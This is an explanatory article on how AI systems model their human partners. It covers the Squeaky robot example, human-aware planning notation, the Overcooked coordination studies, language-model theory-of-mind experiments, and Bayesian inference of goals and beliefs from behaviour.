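# How an AI partner can learn a person's mental model by asking questions

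## What is a person's mental model, and what does it mean for an AI to learn it?

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a task, place or machine works. People use mental models to predict what will happen and plan what to do, but these models can be wrong. An AI system that works alongside people can keep its own model of what they want, believe and know about the task, called a user model. The system can fill in this model by watching people work or asking them questions.

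Researchers at Arizona State University have for years used the example of a robot with an arm, a torso that goes up and down, and small wheels. If it drives with its torso raised or its arm stretched out, it may topple on a turn, so it has to lower its torso and tuck its arm before it moves. Its human teammate may know both rules, one of them, or neither.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) used the example to show how a robot can explain a plan that puzzles an onlooker. Grover, Smith and Kambhampati (2020), in *Model Elicitation through Direct Questioning*, adapted it to show how a robot can ask questions. In their version, a company buys a new robot, but the person still thinks it works like the old one, which had no such rules. Grover's doctoral dissertation, *Human-Aware AI Methods for Active Teaming* (2022), set the example in a medicine warehouse that is too cold for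 people to work in, so an expert named Sam commands a robot named Squeaky. Squeaky has further rules: it can pick up a large box only with its torso raised, and it cannot tuck its arm while holding one. Combined with the rules about moving, these mean that Squeaky can drive with a small box but not with a large one. If Sam didn't know the rules about moving, Sam might well order Squeaky to carry a large box across the room.

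To predict that order, the robot's software has to represent a belief that differs from its own information. In humans, psychologists call this ability theory of mind. It means attributing beliefs, goals and knowledge to others and using them to predict behaviour. The Sally-Anne test is a well-known check for it. A child watches Sally put a marble in a basket and leave the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "in the basket" has separated what Sally believes from where the marble is. Similarly, a good prediction of Sam's commands starts from the rules Sam knows rather than the actual rules.

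Kambhampati (2020), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, cites the test in arguing that AI systems will need to model the people they work with, as people do with each other. Two people who share a task each form a rough model of the other's goals and capabilities, and they use these models to work together smoothly. He calls AI systems that can interact and team up with people in this way "human-aware". An earlier survey, *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2017), gives one reason AI systems need this ability, which is that people bring many expectations to their teammates, some of them subconscious, and teaming is more a matter of cognition than of physical coordination. More recently, Caglar (2025), in *Investigating the Applications of Model Reasoning for Human-Aware AI Systems*, studies how AI agents can reason over their models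 to support people and adapt to them.

### Four models that are easy to confuse

Human-aware planning, the branch of this work that deals with plans of action, uses a notation to show who models whom. R stands for the robot, or any other AI system, and H for the human. The superscript marks whom the model describes. The small subscript marks who holds the model, and is omitted when a party models itself.

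| Symbol | What it is | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Mᴿ | The AI's own task model | Contains both rules; Squeaky's software plans with it |
| Mᴴ | The person's task model | Sam's actual picture of the work, which may lack either rule |
| Mᴴᵣ | The AI's estimate of the person's model | The software's current guess about which rules Sam knows |
| Mᴿₕ | The person's model of the AI | What Sam believes Squeaky knows, wants and will do |

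In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) describe an AI that uses Mᴴᵣ to anticipate what the person will do, so that it can help or at least stay out of the way. It uses Mᴿₕ to work out what the person expects of it. This estimate is also only an approximation, because the AI cannot observe the person's thoughts directly. Kambhampati gives the example of a search-and-rescue robot whose commander is elsewhere with an old map. The commander expects the robot to take the shortest route, but rubble blocks it. The robot can clear the rubble and behave as expected, with extra effort, or it can take another route and report the blockage.

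Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati point out in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* that different problems arise depending on which pair of models disagrees. If Mᴿₕ is wrong about the robot, the robot's best plan looks odd to the person, as when Sam sees Squeaky fold its arm before a short drive. The robot can fix this by explaining its plan, because it can draw on its own model. If Mᴴᵣ is wrong about the person, the robot may expect unrealistic things of them. Explaining does not fix this, because the robot cannot tell which part of its estimate is wrong. It has to get more information, for example by asking a question.

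The four models are hard to separate in the example of the toppling robot. Suppose Sam believes that Squeaky can drive with its arm out. Sam's job is to get boxes moved, so this is a belief about the task and belongs in Mᴴ. It is also a belief about the robot, which would put it in Mᴿₕ. Papers classify it both ways. Sreedharan and colleagues treat the missing rule as a gap in the person's model of the robot, which they close by explaining that moving requires a tucked arm. Grover and colleagues use the term "the human's model" throughout, but introduce it as the person's understanding of the robot's model. Grover's dissertation presents the same questions as a way to refine Mᴴᵣ.

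Sreedharan and colleagues offer a criterion that doesn't settle the matter but does show how awkward the example is. They intend Mᴿ and Mᴴ to be "executable", meaning that the robot or the person can carry out the plans that follow from them. Mᴿₕ and Mᴴᵣ hold only expectations, which may fail. A plan based on Sam's faulty picture would tip the robot over, so by that criterion the picture is an expectation about the robot.

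It is more practical to divide a person's mental model by subject. Knowing how the machine's body behaves is task knowledge, like a driver's knowledge of a forklift. Beliefs about what the AI knows, intends and will do next belong to the person's model of the AI. Sam can be right about the task and wrong about the AI, for instance by knowing that the arm must be tucked in but wrongly assuming that Squeaky will tuck it without an order.

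Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, extended the scheme from four models held by the person or the AI to six. The older framework suited a person who watches a robot and tries to make sense of it, and they wanted one in which the person also acts. The two new models are each side's version of the whole task, M∗ᵣ for the AI and M∗ₕ for the person. Both may differ from the true task model, M∗, which is not one of the six because neither side holds it. In this larger scheme, the fact that Squeaky topples with its arm out is part of M∗, whatever anyone believes. The AI's view of what Sam can do, in M∗ᵣ, can also differ from its view of what Sam thinks Sam can do, in Mᴴᵣ.

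Zahedi and colleagues also sort published methods by the direction in which information travels. Explanations go from the AI to the person and change what the person believes, while answers to an AI's questions go from the person to the AI and refine Mᴴᵣ. Their framework leaves out deeper nesting because, they argue, people seldom reason through many levels of it. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, noted that models of people often involve such second-order beliefs, and that these make the problem harder. One such belief, Sam's belief about what Squeaky has learned about Sam, matters a good deal for an AI that asks questions.

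### Preconditions and effects

To compare Sam's picture with its own, the software needs both in a form it can compute with. Most of this work uses STRIPS, a planning formalism from 1971. A state is a set of facts that are true at the moment, and the planner takes any fact not in the set to be false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A rule, in what follows, is one such precondition or effect. For the robot, the actions look like this:

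- Crouch: no preconditions. Effect: the torso is down.
- Tuck: no preconditions. Effects: the arm is in, and the torso is down.
- Move from room A to room B: the robot must be in room A, with its torso down and its arm in. Effects: the robot is in room B and no longer in room A.

An action *a* is possible in a state *s* only if all its preconditions hold in that state, written pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*. Taking the action removes the facts it makes false and adds the facts it makes true, so the new state is (*s* ∖ dels(*a*)) ∪ adds(*a*). Suppose the robot is in room A with its torso up and its arm out. It cannot move yet, because moving requires the torso to be down and the arm to be in. Tucking makes both true. Moving then replaces "in room A" with "in room B" and leaves the torso down and the arm in.

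Two preconditions in Sam's version of the move action are uncertain, so Grover and colleagues mark them as possible. Each is either in Sam's model or not, which makes four candidate models. With *n* uncertain preconditions and effects, there are 2ⁿ candidates, or 1,024 when *n* is 10. Grover and colleagues assume that one of the candidates is Sam's real model. If the candidates leave out something Sam believes, such as that the robot must also lock its wheels, none of them is right.

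The candidates matter because they lead to different plans. A person who knows neither rule will send the robot straight to room B. One who knows only the crouch rule will have it crouch first, and one who knows only the arm rule will have it tuck first. For a person who knows both, Grover and colleagues give the plan crouch, tuck, move. But they also describe tucking as lowering the torso, so a person who knows both rules and this effect can leave out the crouch. The resulting plan, tuck and then move, is the same as that of someone who knows only the arm rule. Depending on what Sam believes about effects, it can therefore be impossible to tell from Sam's plan which preconditions Sam knows. Grover and colleagues address the technical problem of choosing questions whose answers distinguish such cases.

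### What a user model can hold

Rules are only part of what an AI might represent about a person. Chakraborti and Kambhampati name beliefs, desires, intentions, preferences and expectations, and add physical capabilities. For Sam, a detailed user model could include:

- goals, such as getting a particular box onto the second table before the end of the shift
- beliefs about the current situation, for example that the box is still on the first table
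- known rules, such as that the torso must be down before a move
- skill, meaning how reliably Sam can put a long plan together without a mistake
- habits, such as always clearing the small boxes first

Grover and colleagues' robot learns only the rules the person knows. It supplies the starting situation and the goal as part of each question, and most of the analysis assumes that the person is skilled enough to find an optimal plan. Kambhampati describes a range of models, from full cause-and-effect descriptions to "shallow" ones that record only which actions tend to go together, and suggests that an AI can sometimes work with less than the full description.

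Tutoring software has long used simpler user models, which its designers call student models. Many reduce a student to a mastery score for each concept. Bayesian knowledge tracing, for example, treats mastery of a concept as hidden and updates its probability after each exercise, allowing for slips and lucky guesses. Grover and colleagues call this kind of model shallow too. Nobody can tell from a score of 0.7 for "driving the robot" whether Sam has missed the crouch rule or the arm rule.

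A designer could narrow this contrast by giving each rule its own score. Human tutors have also long asked questions to detect specific misconceptions. Grover's example is a multiple-choice problem about how long it takes to travel 100 miles at 50 miles an hour. One option is 5,000, and a student who picks it has multiplied the two numbers and does not understand how speed, distance and time are related. But a list of scores, however fine-grained, does not show how the rules produce behaviour. If the rules have preconditions and effects, a planner can compute what Sam would order in a new situation.

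The two kinds of system also have different goals. A tutor aims to change what the student knows. Grover and colleagues' robot aims only to find out what Sam's model is, right or wrong, and may already have the correct rules itself. If Sam has never heard of the arm rule, the robot succeeds once its estimate of Sam's model leaves that rule out, even if it never tells Sam about the rule.

### The "first step" claim

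Grover and colleagues make their broadest claim in this comparison with tutoring. They write that their work differs because it learns a detailed model of the person for collaboration. They call it "the first step towards having informative interaction with the user", which they say is meant to improve collaboration. Grover repeats the sentence in the dissertation.

The claim appears in the discussion of related work, and the 2020 paper's experiments do not test it. The experiments had no human participants and used a standard planning problem from a competition in place of a person's model. The results therefore bear on whether software can generate suitable questions, but not on whether a team then works better.

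Asking questions does not by itself make an AI transparent or correctable. An AI is transparent if a person can correctly predict what it knows, where it is uncertain and what it will do next; a high rating for clarity is not enough. It is correctable if a person can notice its mistaken beliefs or actions and change them, and the changes take effect. Grover and colleagues did not promise either property. Their questions improve Mᴴᵣ, the AI's estimate of Sam, whereas transparency depends on Mᴿₕ, Sam's model of the AI. To correct the AI, Sam would also need a way to access and change its estimate of him.

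## Does an AI collaborate better when it has a model of its partner?

Building a user model takes computing and, if the AI asks questions, the person's time, so it is worth doing only if the two then work better together. Most of the experiments on this use a cooperative cooking game, but they grew out of a question about competitive games. By 2019, AI agents that had practised only with other AI agents were doing well against human experts at games such as Go and Dota 2. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues explained why training without people did so little harm to the agents' performance in these games, and predicted that it would do much more harm when the AI and the person were on the same side.

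### Why a wrong assumption costs more in cooperation

Their explanation uses two small game trees. In each, the AI chooses left or right, then the person chooses left or right, and the two choices determine the reward.

In the competitive game, the person wants the AI's reward to be low. If the AI goes right, it gets 3 or 7, depending on the person's reply. It assumes it will get 3, and goes right because it expects even less on the left. If the person then blunders, the AI's prediction was wrong, but it gets 7 instead of 3.

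In the cooperative game, both players receive the same reward. If the AI goes left, they each get 8 or 1, depending on the person's reply. The AI assumes its partner will choose the 8, so it goes left. If the person makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

Let *r*(*a*, *h*) be the reward when the AI plays *a* and the person plays *h*. The competitive planner aims for maxₐ minₕ *r*(*a*, *h*), the highest reward it can guarantee whatever the person plays, so an unexpected reply can only raise its reward. The cooperative planner that assumes an ideal partner aims for maxₐ maxₕ *r*(*a*, *h*), the highest reward possible, which an unexpected reply can only reduce.

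With a model of its partner, the AI can replace the assumption with a probability. If the person finds the good reply with probability *q*, going left has an expected reward of 8*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 7*q*. If going right guaranteed a reward of 5 (a figure added here for illustration), the AI should go left only if *q* is above 4/7, or about 57%. It should therefore take the risk with a skilled partner but not with a beginner. Software that assumes Sam knows every rule about Squeaky makes the same kind of assumption as the cooperative planner, so it may wait for an order to tuck the arm and never receive one.

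### The 2019 kitchen experiment

To test their prediction, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. The game has five kitchens, which pose different problems. In one, the cooks keep bumping into each other, and in another, neither can make a soup alone.

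The researchers first recorded pairs of people playing, about 16 games per kitchen, and split the recordings in two. They used one half to make an imitation model by behaviour cloning, which means training a network to predict the action a person would take in a given situation. They made a second imitation model from the other half and used it as a simulated human partner in the tests.

They then compared three kinds of agent that learned the game by trial and error. A self-play agent practised with a copy of itself. A population agent practised with a small group of other learning agents. A third agent practised with the first imitation model, so its partner behaved roughly like a person.

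The self-play and population agents scored very well with partners trained the same way. With the simulated human, they struggled to match even an agent that copied human moves. The agent trained with the imitation model did much better. The simulated human's poor play explains only part of the drop in scores, because an agent trained with that exact partner scored far higher with it.

Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one of the three agents. The agent with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of the other agents in the remaining two. Overall, it scored significantly higher than both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population agent (p < .01). These results exclude 41 games in which the recording was broken or the person mostly watched or obstructed the AI. When the researchers analysed all the data, the lead over the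 self-play agent fell just short of significance (p = .06).

The gap was smaller with real people than with the simulated partner, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people adapt. In the ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents would usually move in only one direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, and kept colliding with their partner until the person gave way. In the cramped kitchen, they always took the same path to the serving counter, and people learned to stay off it. When a person works around the AI's bad assumptions, the score reflects less of the harm those assumptions cause, but the person has to adapt for both partners.

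Carroll and colleagues also tested agents that planned ahead instead of learning by trial and error, and found that a human model could hurt these agents' performance. A planner that assumed an ideal partner did badly, largely because it overestimated how fast the other cook would move. When the researchers gave it an exact model of the simulated partner, its score recovered. But when they gave it the other imitation model, which came from different recordings of the same game, the two cooks often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. Both chose their actions deterministically in this test, so no randomness could break the loop.

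The planner with the poor model treated an estimate as a fact. A robot that plans using Mᴴᵣ, its estimate of the person's model, could go wrong in the same way if the estimate is slightly off and its plan doesn't allow for the error.

### Training with many artificial partners

Carroll and colleagues raised another possible explanation for their 2019 results. The imitation model was more erratic than a self-play partner, so the agent that trained with it had to cope with more situations. That variety may have helped the agent, rather than the model's resemblance to people. The researchers thought this unlikely but could not rule it out.

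Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced Fictitious Co-Play, a method that relies only on variety among training partners. They trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points and saved a copy of each when it was untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. They then froze these copies and trained a new agent to play well with all of them. The different starting points produce different conventions, such as which way to step when two cooks meet, while saving copies at different stages provides a range of skill levels.

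The new agent outscored one that had trained with a human imitation model, both with simulated partners and in a study with 114 people, who also preferred it. Differences in skill among its training partners mattered most. When the agent trained only with expert partners, without their early stages, the average number of soups per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a simulated human and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner.

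The comparison put the human model at a slight disadvantage. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and used half of that data to train the imitation model, so a better one might have narrowed the gap. But they found that their version of the 2019 method did better than the original in three kitchens and worse in two, so the baseline was not unreasonably weak.

Variety helps partly because people follow different conventions, as players did in a user study in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023). The convention learned through ordinary self-play worked well in only half of the situations where conventions mattered. The best agent in the study had discovered several human-like conventions and could also handle departures from them.

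But the artificial partners in these methods are all trained to get the highest score. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) showed how this can fail in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*. In one of their kitchens, cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are far away. Every partner produced by Fictitious Co-Play learned to cook only onions, and so did the agent that trained with them. When its partner started a tomato soup, the agent ruined it by adding onions.

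Yu and colleagues gave half of their artificial partners a hidden preference, defined by random weights on events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. The other half still aimed for the highest score. An agent trained with this mixture scored 277.9 with a scripted partner that preferred tomatoes, while agents from three other methods scored between 15.6 and 23.3. The advantage with 60 human volunteers was smaller and depended on the kitchen. In a kitchen with several possible orders, the agent averaged 382.5 points, while the other agents averaged 317 to 324. Scores differed little in the two simplest onion-only kitchens.

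This method also uses no human data, but it assumes that people may care about something other than the score. Someone also has to choose the list of events that a person might care about. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains its partner model first on a population of simulated agents and then on a limited amount of human play.

### The 2026 study: a partner model that nobody designed

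Most of these agents trained and played in the same kitchen. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the partner and the kitchen in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained a set of partners across thousands of computer-generated kitchens and saved copies of each partner from early, midway and late in training. They then trained a new agent with these copies, also across many kitchens.

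As a second task, the agent had to predict at every step what the whole kitchen would look like one step later, given its own next action. That depends partly on how the kitchen works, for instance that a pot with two onions will hold three after someone adds another, and partly on what the partner does. So to predict well, the agent has to carry some information about the partner in its internal state.

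The researchers recruited 73 people and assigned each to one of two standard kitchens, where they played one game with each of six agents in random order. The new agent scored significantly higher than the other five, including Fictitious Co-Play, even though four of the five had trained in those kitchens and the new agent had never seen them. People also rated the new agent as more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

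When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task, scores clearly dropped. They tested this only with artificial partners, so nobody knows how much worse the reduced agent would do with people. Without the task, the agent loses practice in predicting the kitchen as well as its partner, so the drop alone does not show that modelling the partner was what mattered.

Other tests do suggest that the agent represents its partner. It predicted people's moves better than chance, and its predictions were more accurate in games with higher scores. A simple classifier could identify from the agent's internal state whether an artificial partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and the classifier became more accurate as the game went on. When the researchers applied the same classifier to games with people, the players it classed as "late" reported the most experience with Overcooked,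 though the classes matched reported experience only loosely.

The agent also behaved differently depending on its partner. In one situation, it holds an onion while the nearer pot needs two more onions and the farther pot needs one. With a skilled partner, it tends to use the nearer pot because it can rely on the partner to bring the last onion. With a weak partner, it tends to take the onion to the farther pot so that at least one soup starts cooking.

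This weakens the case for only one kind of human model, a general model of how people play that developers build from recordings before the AI plays with anyone. In Overcooked, varied artificial partners seem to make that kind unnecessary. But none of the six agents that people played with in the 2026 study had learned from human data, so the study did not compare the new method with an up-to-date version of the 2019 one.

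During play, the best agent appears to form an estimate of its particular partner, because its training rewarded it for doing so. The 2026 work removes the need for someone to design that estimate by hand, but the results do not show that an AI can do without one.

The estimate also lacks detail. Zhang and colleagues found that it captures a partner's broad skill rather than what the partner intends to do next. The mastery scores in older tutoring software have the same limitation. Because the estimate is part of a network's internal activity, Sam could not read or correct it.

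Using Overcooked limits what these studies can show. Both players see the whole kitchen, and people learn the rules in a tutorial before they start, so they rarely have Sam's problem, a false belief about how the machine works. The experiments mostly measure how well an AI adjusts to someone's skill, habits and tastes.

### A language-model teammate with and without theory of mind

Language models can write the estimate in words. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, a separate group, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), built an Overcooked teammate on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave it a theory-of-mind module that they could switch on or off. Every 75 time steps, the module read the game history and wrote a short note about the person. One note described a player who seemed to favour the most urgent orders and prepare bread first, and recommended that the agent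 adapt to this. The module then passed each note to the parts of the system that chose actions and wrote messages.

Participants made three kinds of burger, worth 15 to 25 points each, within a time limit. The researchers recruited 80 people and kept the data from 68. Each person played three games with the module on and three with it off, but knew only that there were two agents of different colours. The researchers also split the participants into four groups according to who could send messages. The table shows the average of the participants' best scores.

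| Who could send messages | People | Module off | Module on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 16 | 163.75 | 165.00 |
| Only the AI | 17 | 168.53 | 169.71 |
| Only the person | 17 | 175.59 | 168.53 |
| Nobody | 18 | 177.22 | 180.83 |

The module had no significant effect on the score. In every group, scores with and without it differed by less than half the value of the lowest-scoring burger, and in one group the score was lower with the module on. Yet people agreed more strongly that the agent understood them when the module was on, by about a third of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.336), so feeling understood is poor evidence that a team is performing better. Their sense of understanding the agent also rose, but only about half as much (*d* = 0.177).

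The module did help in a preliminary test with a fixed, rule-based teammate, where the agent averaged 136 points over ten games with it and 115.5 over ten without it. People may have made up that difference by adapting to whichever agent they had, as Carroll and colleagues suspected in 2019. Taking each person's best game out of three could also hide a benefit if the module mainly prevented bad games.

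Communication had a clearer effect on the score, and this effect was significant. Teams did best when neither side could send messages and worst when both could. People steered with the keyboard and had to click a button with the mouse to send one of 11 fixed messages, so each message interrupted their cooking. Most of those who could send messages averaged fewer than one per game. Many found the AI's messages hard to follow while playing and watched what it did instead, although some who read them said they had avoided duplicating work.

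This is a limited reason for caution about having an AI ask questions. The messages were requests and announcements, such as saying that the team needed bread, and none was designed to find out what the person believed. The players were also busy every second, whereas answering a question before a shift would distract Sam much less.

GPT-4o mini is also much weaker than the models available in late 2026. Participants noticed its poor planning, and some complained that the agent said one thing and did another. A stronger model might write better notes and use them better.

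The closest later test, *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also used older models, GPT-4o and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. It applied up to four published methods for improving theory of mind to these models. Two methods change the prompt, for example by telling the model to take the user's perspective, and two train the model further. The methods raised scores on the usual tests, which are stories with multiple-choice questions in the tradition of the Sally-Anne test.

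With simulated users, however, no method significantly improved results on practical tasks such as mathematics, coding and editing. On a set of school and university problems, the best method raised GPT-4o's score only from 83.2% to 83.4%, and every modified version of Llama did slightly worse than the original. Several methods produced significant gains in conversations about emotional problems, but the best overall improvement was only 0.21 points, on scores of about 7.5. When 100 people compared the replies in their own conversations, they often did not notice the improvement.

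*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) reports a result in the other direction, from a small pilot in which a robot did not know which of several goals its human partner had. Teams needed an average of 5.2 steps when the robot's language model had a theory-of-mind module, 6.4 when it did not, and 10.2 with an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The pilot is too small to settle much, but the pattern makes sense. In the burger kitchen, both players could see the orders on the screen, so a note about the person added little. When the goal is hidden, the robot cannot plan well until it has some idea of what the person wants.

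### Does knowing what people think help to predict what they do?

A partner model could fail to help because the AI's estimate is wrong, or because the AI cannot use a correct one effectively. Researchers can tell these apart by giving an AI the person's own account of what they were thinking. *Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected the data for such a test from 50 people working in pairs.

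The pairs did the Map Task, a classic social science experiment. A Guide has a map with a route on it, a Follower has the same map without the route, and the Guide explains by text chat where the Follower should draw. In about half of the sessions, the Guide could also watch the Follower draw. Participants briefly reported their thoughts at three points in the session. Afterwards they labelled every action with whether the team's goal was clear, whether they thought their partner understood, and why they had acted as they did. The dataset contains 2,987 labelled actions.

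Chen and colleagues then asked language models to predict each person's next action. Guides could only send messages, so the table covers only Followers, who could also draw, erase, undo or start again. It shows how often the models predicted the right type of action. In each cell, the first number is for sessions in which the Guide could see the drawing, and the second is for sessions in which the Guide could not.

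| Model | History only | With step-by-step reasoning | With a mental state the model predicted | With the person's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.58 / 0.59 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.61 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.47 / 0.54 | 0.56 / 0.57 | 0.60 / 0.53 | 0.51 / 0.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 0.48 / 0.51 | 0.51 / 0.51 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.51 / 0.53 | 0.50 / 0.53 | 0.48 / 0.55 |

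The person's own labels raised accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons and left it unchanged in the eighth, but the gains were small, from 0.01 to 0.07. Accuracy sometimes rose more when the model reasoned step by step with no information about the person's thoughts, or when it used its own guess at the person's mental state. For Claude, in sessions where the Guide could see the drawing, the guess raised accuracy by 0.13 and the person's labels by only 0.04.

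Results on other measures were less consistent. With the labels, GPT-5.5's predictions of what Followers would write became much less similar to the real messages when the Guide could see the drawing (0.32 to 0.17), and slightly more similar when the Guide could not (0.36 to 0.38). Llama's predictions of where Followers would draw got worse when the Guide could see the drawing and better when the Guide could not. The test set contained only six sessions, so some of these changes may be noise.

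Chen and colleagues conclude that the labels contain useful information that current models do not use reliably. The labels themselves may be part of the problem. For example, they record that a person was "executing an agreed-upon plan", but not what the person thought the plan was. Similarly, knowing which rules Sam has missed would help Squeaky much more than knowing that Sam feels confident about the next order.

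The models also tried to predict the labels themselves. Without extra training, they correctly identified a Follower's view of the team's goal in 64% to 75% of cases. Instructions and replies in the chat often make that view plain. The models did far worse at identifying why a Guide had sent a particular message, getting 23% to 32% right. Much of a Guide's reasoning about the route and the Follower's progress never appears in the chat, so a model that has only the record of the session has little evidence of it.

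## What can an AI learn by watching a person, and what does it miss?

An observer can often work out what people want and believe from what they do. If someone walks to the fridge, looks inside and leaves empty-handed, they probably wanted something they expected to find there. This reasoning assumes that people act fairly sensibly given their goals and beliefs. AI researchers often make it precise with Bayes' rule, which shows how to update probabilities given new evidence. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) describes this approach, called Bayesian theory of mind, as the mainstream way to model uncertainty about what others are thinking.

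### From actions to goals and beliefs

The AI starts with a list of mental states the person might be in, each a combination of goals and beliefs, and gives each one a probability. It then works out how likely the person's actions would be in each mental state, and raises the probability of the states that best account for them. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, use a version of the rule that looks like this:

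P(*m* | *s*, *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *m*, *s*) × P(*m*)

- *m* is a possible mental state.
- *s* is the series of situations the person has been in so far.
- *a* is the series of actions the person has taken.
- P(*m*), the prior, is the probability of the mental state before the AI has watched anything.
- P(*a* | *m*, *s*), the likelihood, is the probability that someone in that mental state would have acted this way.
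- P(*m* | *s*, *a*), the posterior, is the probability of the mental state after the AI has watched the actions.
- ∝ means "is proportional to". The AI divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

To calculate the likelihood, the AI needs a model of how people choose. In a common model, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(*βQ*). *Q* measures how well the action would serve the person's goals if their beliefs were true, and *β* measures how reliably they pick the best action. When *β* is zero, the person chooses at random, and as it grows, they choose the best action more often. Researchers call this noisy rationality, because it allows for mistakes but treats them as random.

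The AI can update its estimate each time the person acts. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) lists every combination of goal and starting situation and gives each a weight. After each action, it multiplies each weight by the likelihood of that action under that combination. But none of the combinations includes a false belief, because the method assumes that the person knows the true state of the environment, which software that watches Sam cannot assume.

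An AI also has to infer a person's goals and beliefs together, because what an action suggests about one depends on what the AI assumes about the other. *MMToM-QA* (2024), a test of theory of mind set in simulated homes, includes scenes in which someone looking for an object passes a container without opening it and does not go back. If they want a wine glass, they probably don't think there is one inside, but if they think there is, they are probably looking for something else.

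### Several explanations for one order

Suppose Squeaky's arm is out and Sam orders it to move to room B without ordering it to tuck its arm first. The table applies Bayes' rule to four explanations for this, using numbers invented for illustration.

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of leaving out the tuck | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam does not know the arm rule | 30% | 95% | 61% |
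| Sam knows the rule but thinks the arm is already in | 10% | 95% | 20% |
| Sam knows the rule, sees that the arm is out and accepts the risk | 10% | 60% | 13% |
| Sam knows the rule, sees that the arm is out and wants to avoid the risk, but slips | 50% | 5% | 5% |

In the first row, for example, the product is 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285. The four products add up to 0.465, and 0.285 is 61% of that. A single order has roughly doubled the probability that Sam doesn't know the rule, but there is still a 39% chance that Sam does. It matters which explanation is right because each calls for a different response. Sam may need to learn the rule, hear where the arm is, discuss the risk or just check the order.

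If Sam leaves out the tuck again the next time the arm is out, the probability of a slip falls to about 0.3%. But the first explanation is still exactly three times as likely as the second, because both predict the same order with the same probability. Seeing that order again cannot distinguish between them. Other evidence might, such as a camera recording of Sam looking straight at the extended arm.

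Watching is even less useful if the arm is always in when Sam gives an order. The order is then "move" whether or not Sam knows the rule. The likelihoods are equal, so the probability that Sam doesn't know the rule stays at 30%, however many orders the software sees. The software would learn nothing about this part of Sam's mental model until the arm was out, when a wrong order could topple the robot. But it can ask in advance what Sam would order if the arm were out. Grover and colleagues envisage an AI that builds a general model from recorded behaviour and then refines it by asking questions.

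The same difficulty affects any attempt to predict what someone will do in an unfamiliar situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical bounds on how accurate such predictions can be when they are based on behaviour alone. The paper is mainly about predicting AI systems. Its bounds apply even if the observer can assume that the agent acts on an internal model of the world.

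Some mental states may also show less in behaviour than others. In a navigation task in *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025), inference was nearly perfect for agents' motivations but less than 50% accurate for their belief systems. Agents could behave neutrally for as long as they liked, which revealed little about their beliefs. These belief systems seem closer to general outlooks than to a missing rule about a robot's arm, so the figures don't apply directly to Sam. For future work, the paper suggests asking agents to explain their decisions or respond to hypothetical cases.

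### Telling a goal from a mistake

In the warehouse table, accepting the risk is a preference of Sam's, while not knowing the rule is an error. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that an observer cannot separate preferences from errors using behaviour alone, even if the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

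One model divides a person into two parts. A reward function, *R*, describes what the person wants by giving a value to each action in each situation. A planner, *p*, turns those wants into behaviour, and includes any biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. Together they produce a policy, *π*, which is what the person does in each situation. The observer knows *π* and has to find a planner and reward function for which *p*(*R*) = *π*.

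The trouble is that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that fits. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces *π*. Suppose Sam always orders a tuck before a move. All of these accounts fit Sam's behaviour perfectly:

- Sam wants the robot to stay upright and plans well.
- Sam wants nothing at all and orders the tuck regardless.
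- Sam values giving exactly these orders for their own sake.
- Sam wants the robot to topple, but plans so perversely that it never does.

Preferring the simplest account does not identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward function. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. The second and third accounts need only a little more code than the policy, so they are about as simple as possible. The fourth account is the first with two signs reversed, so those two are about equally simple.

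A sensible account has to contain more information, such as which of a person's choices are biased and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that it is more complex than the absurd ones, though they argue for this informally.

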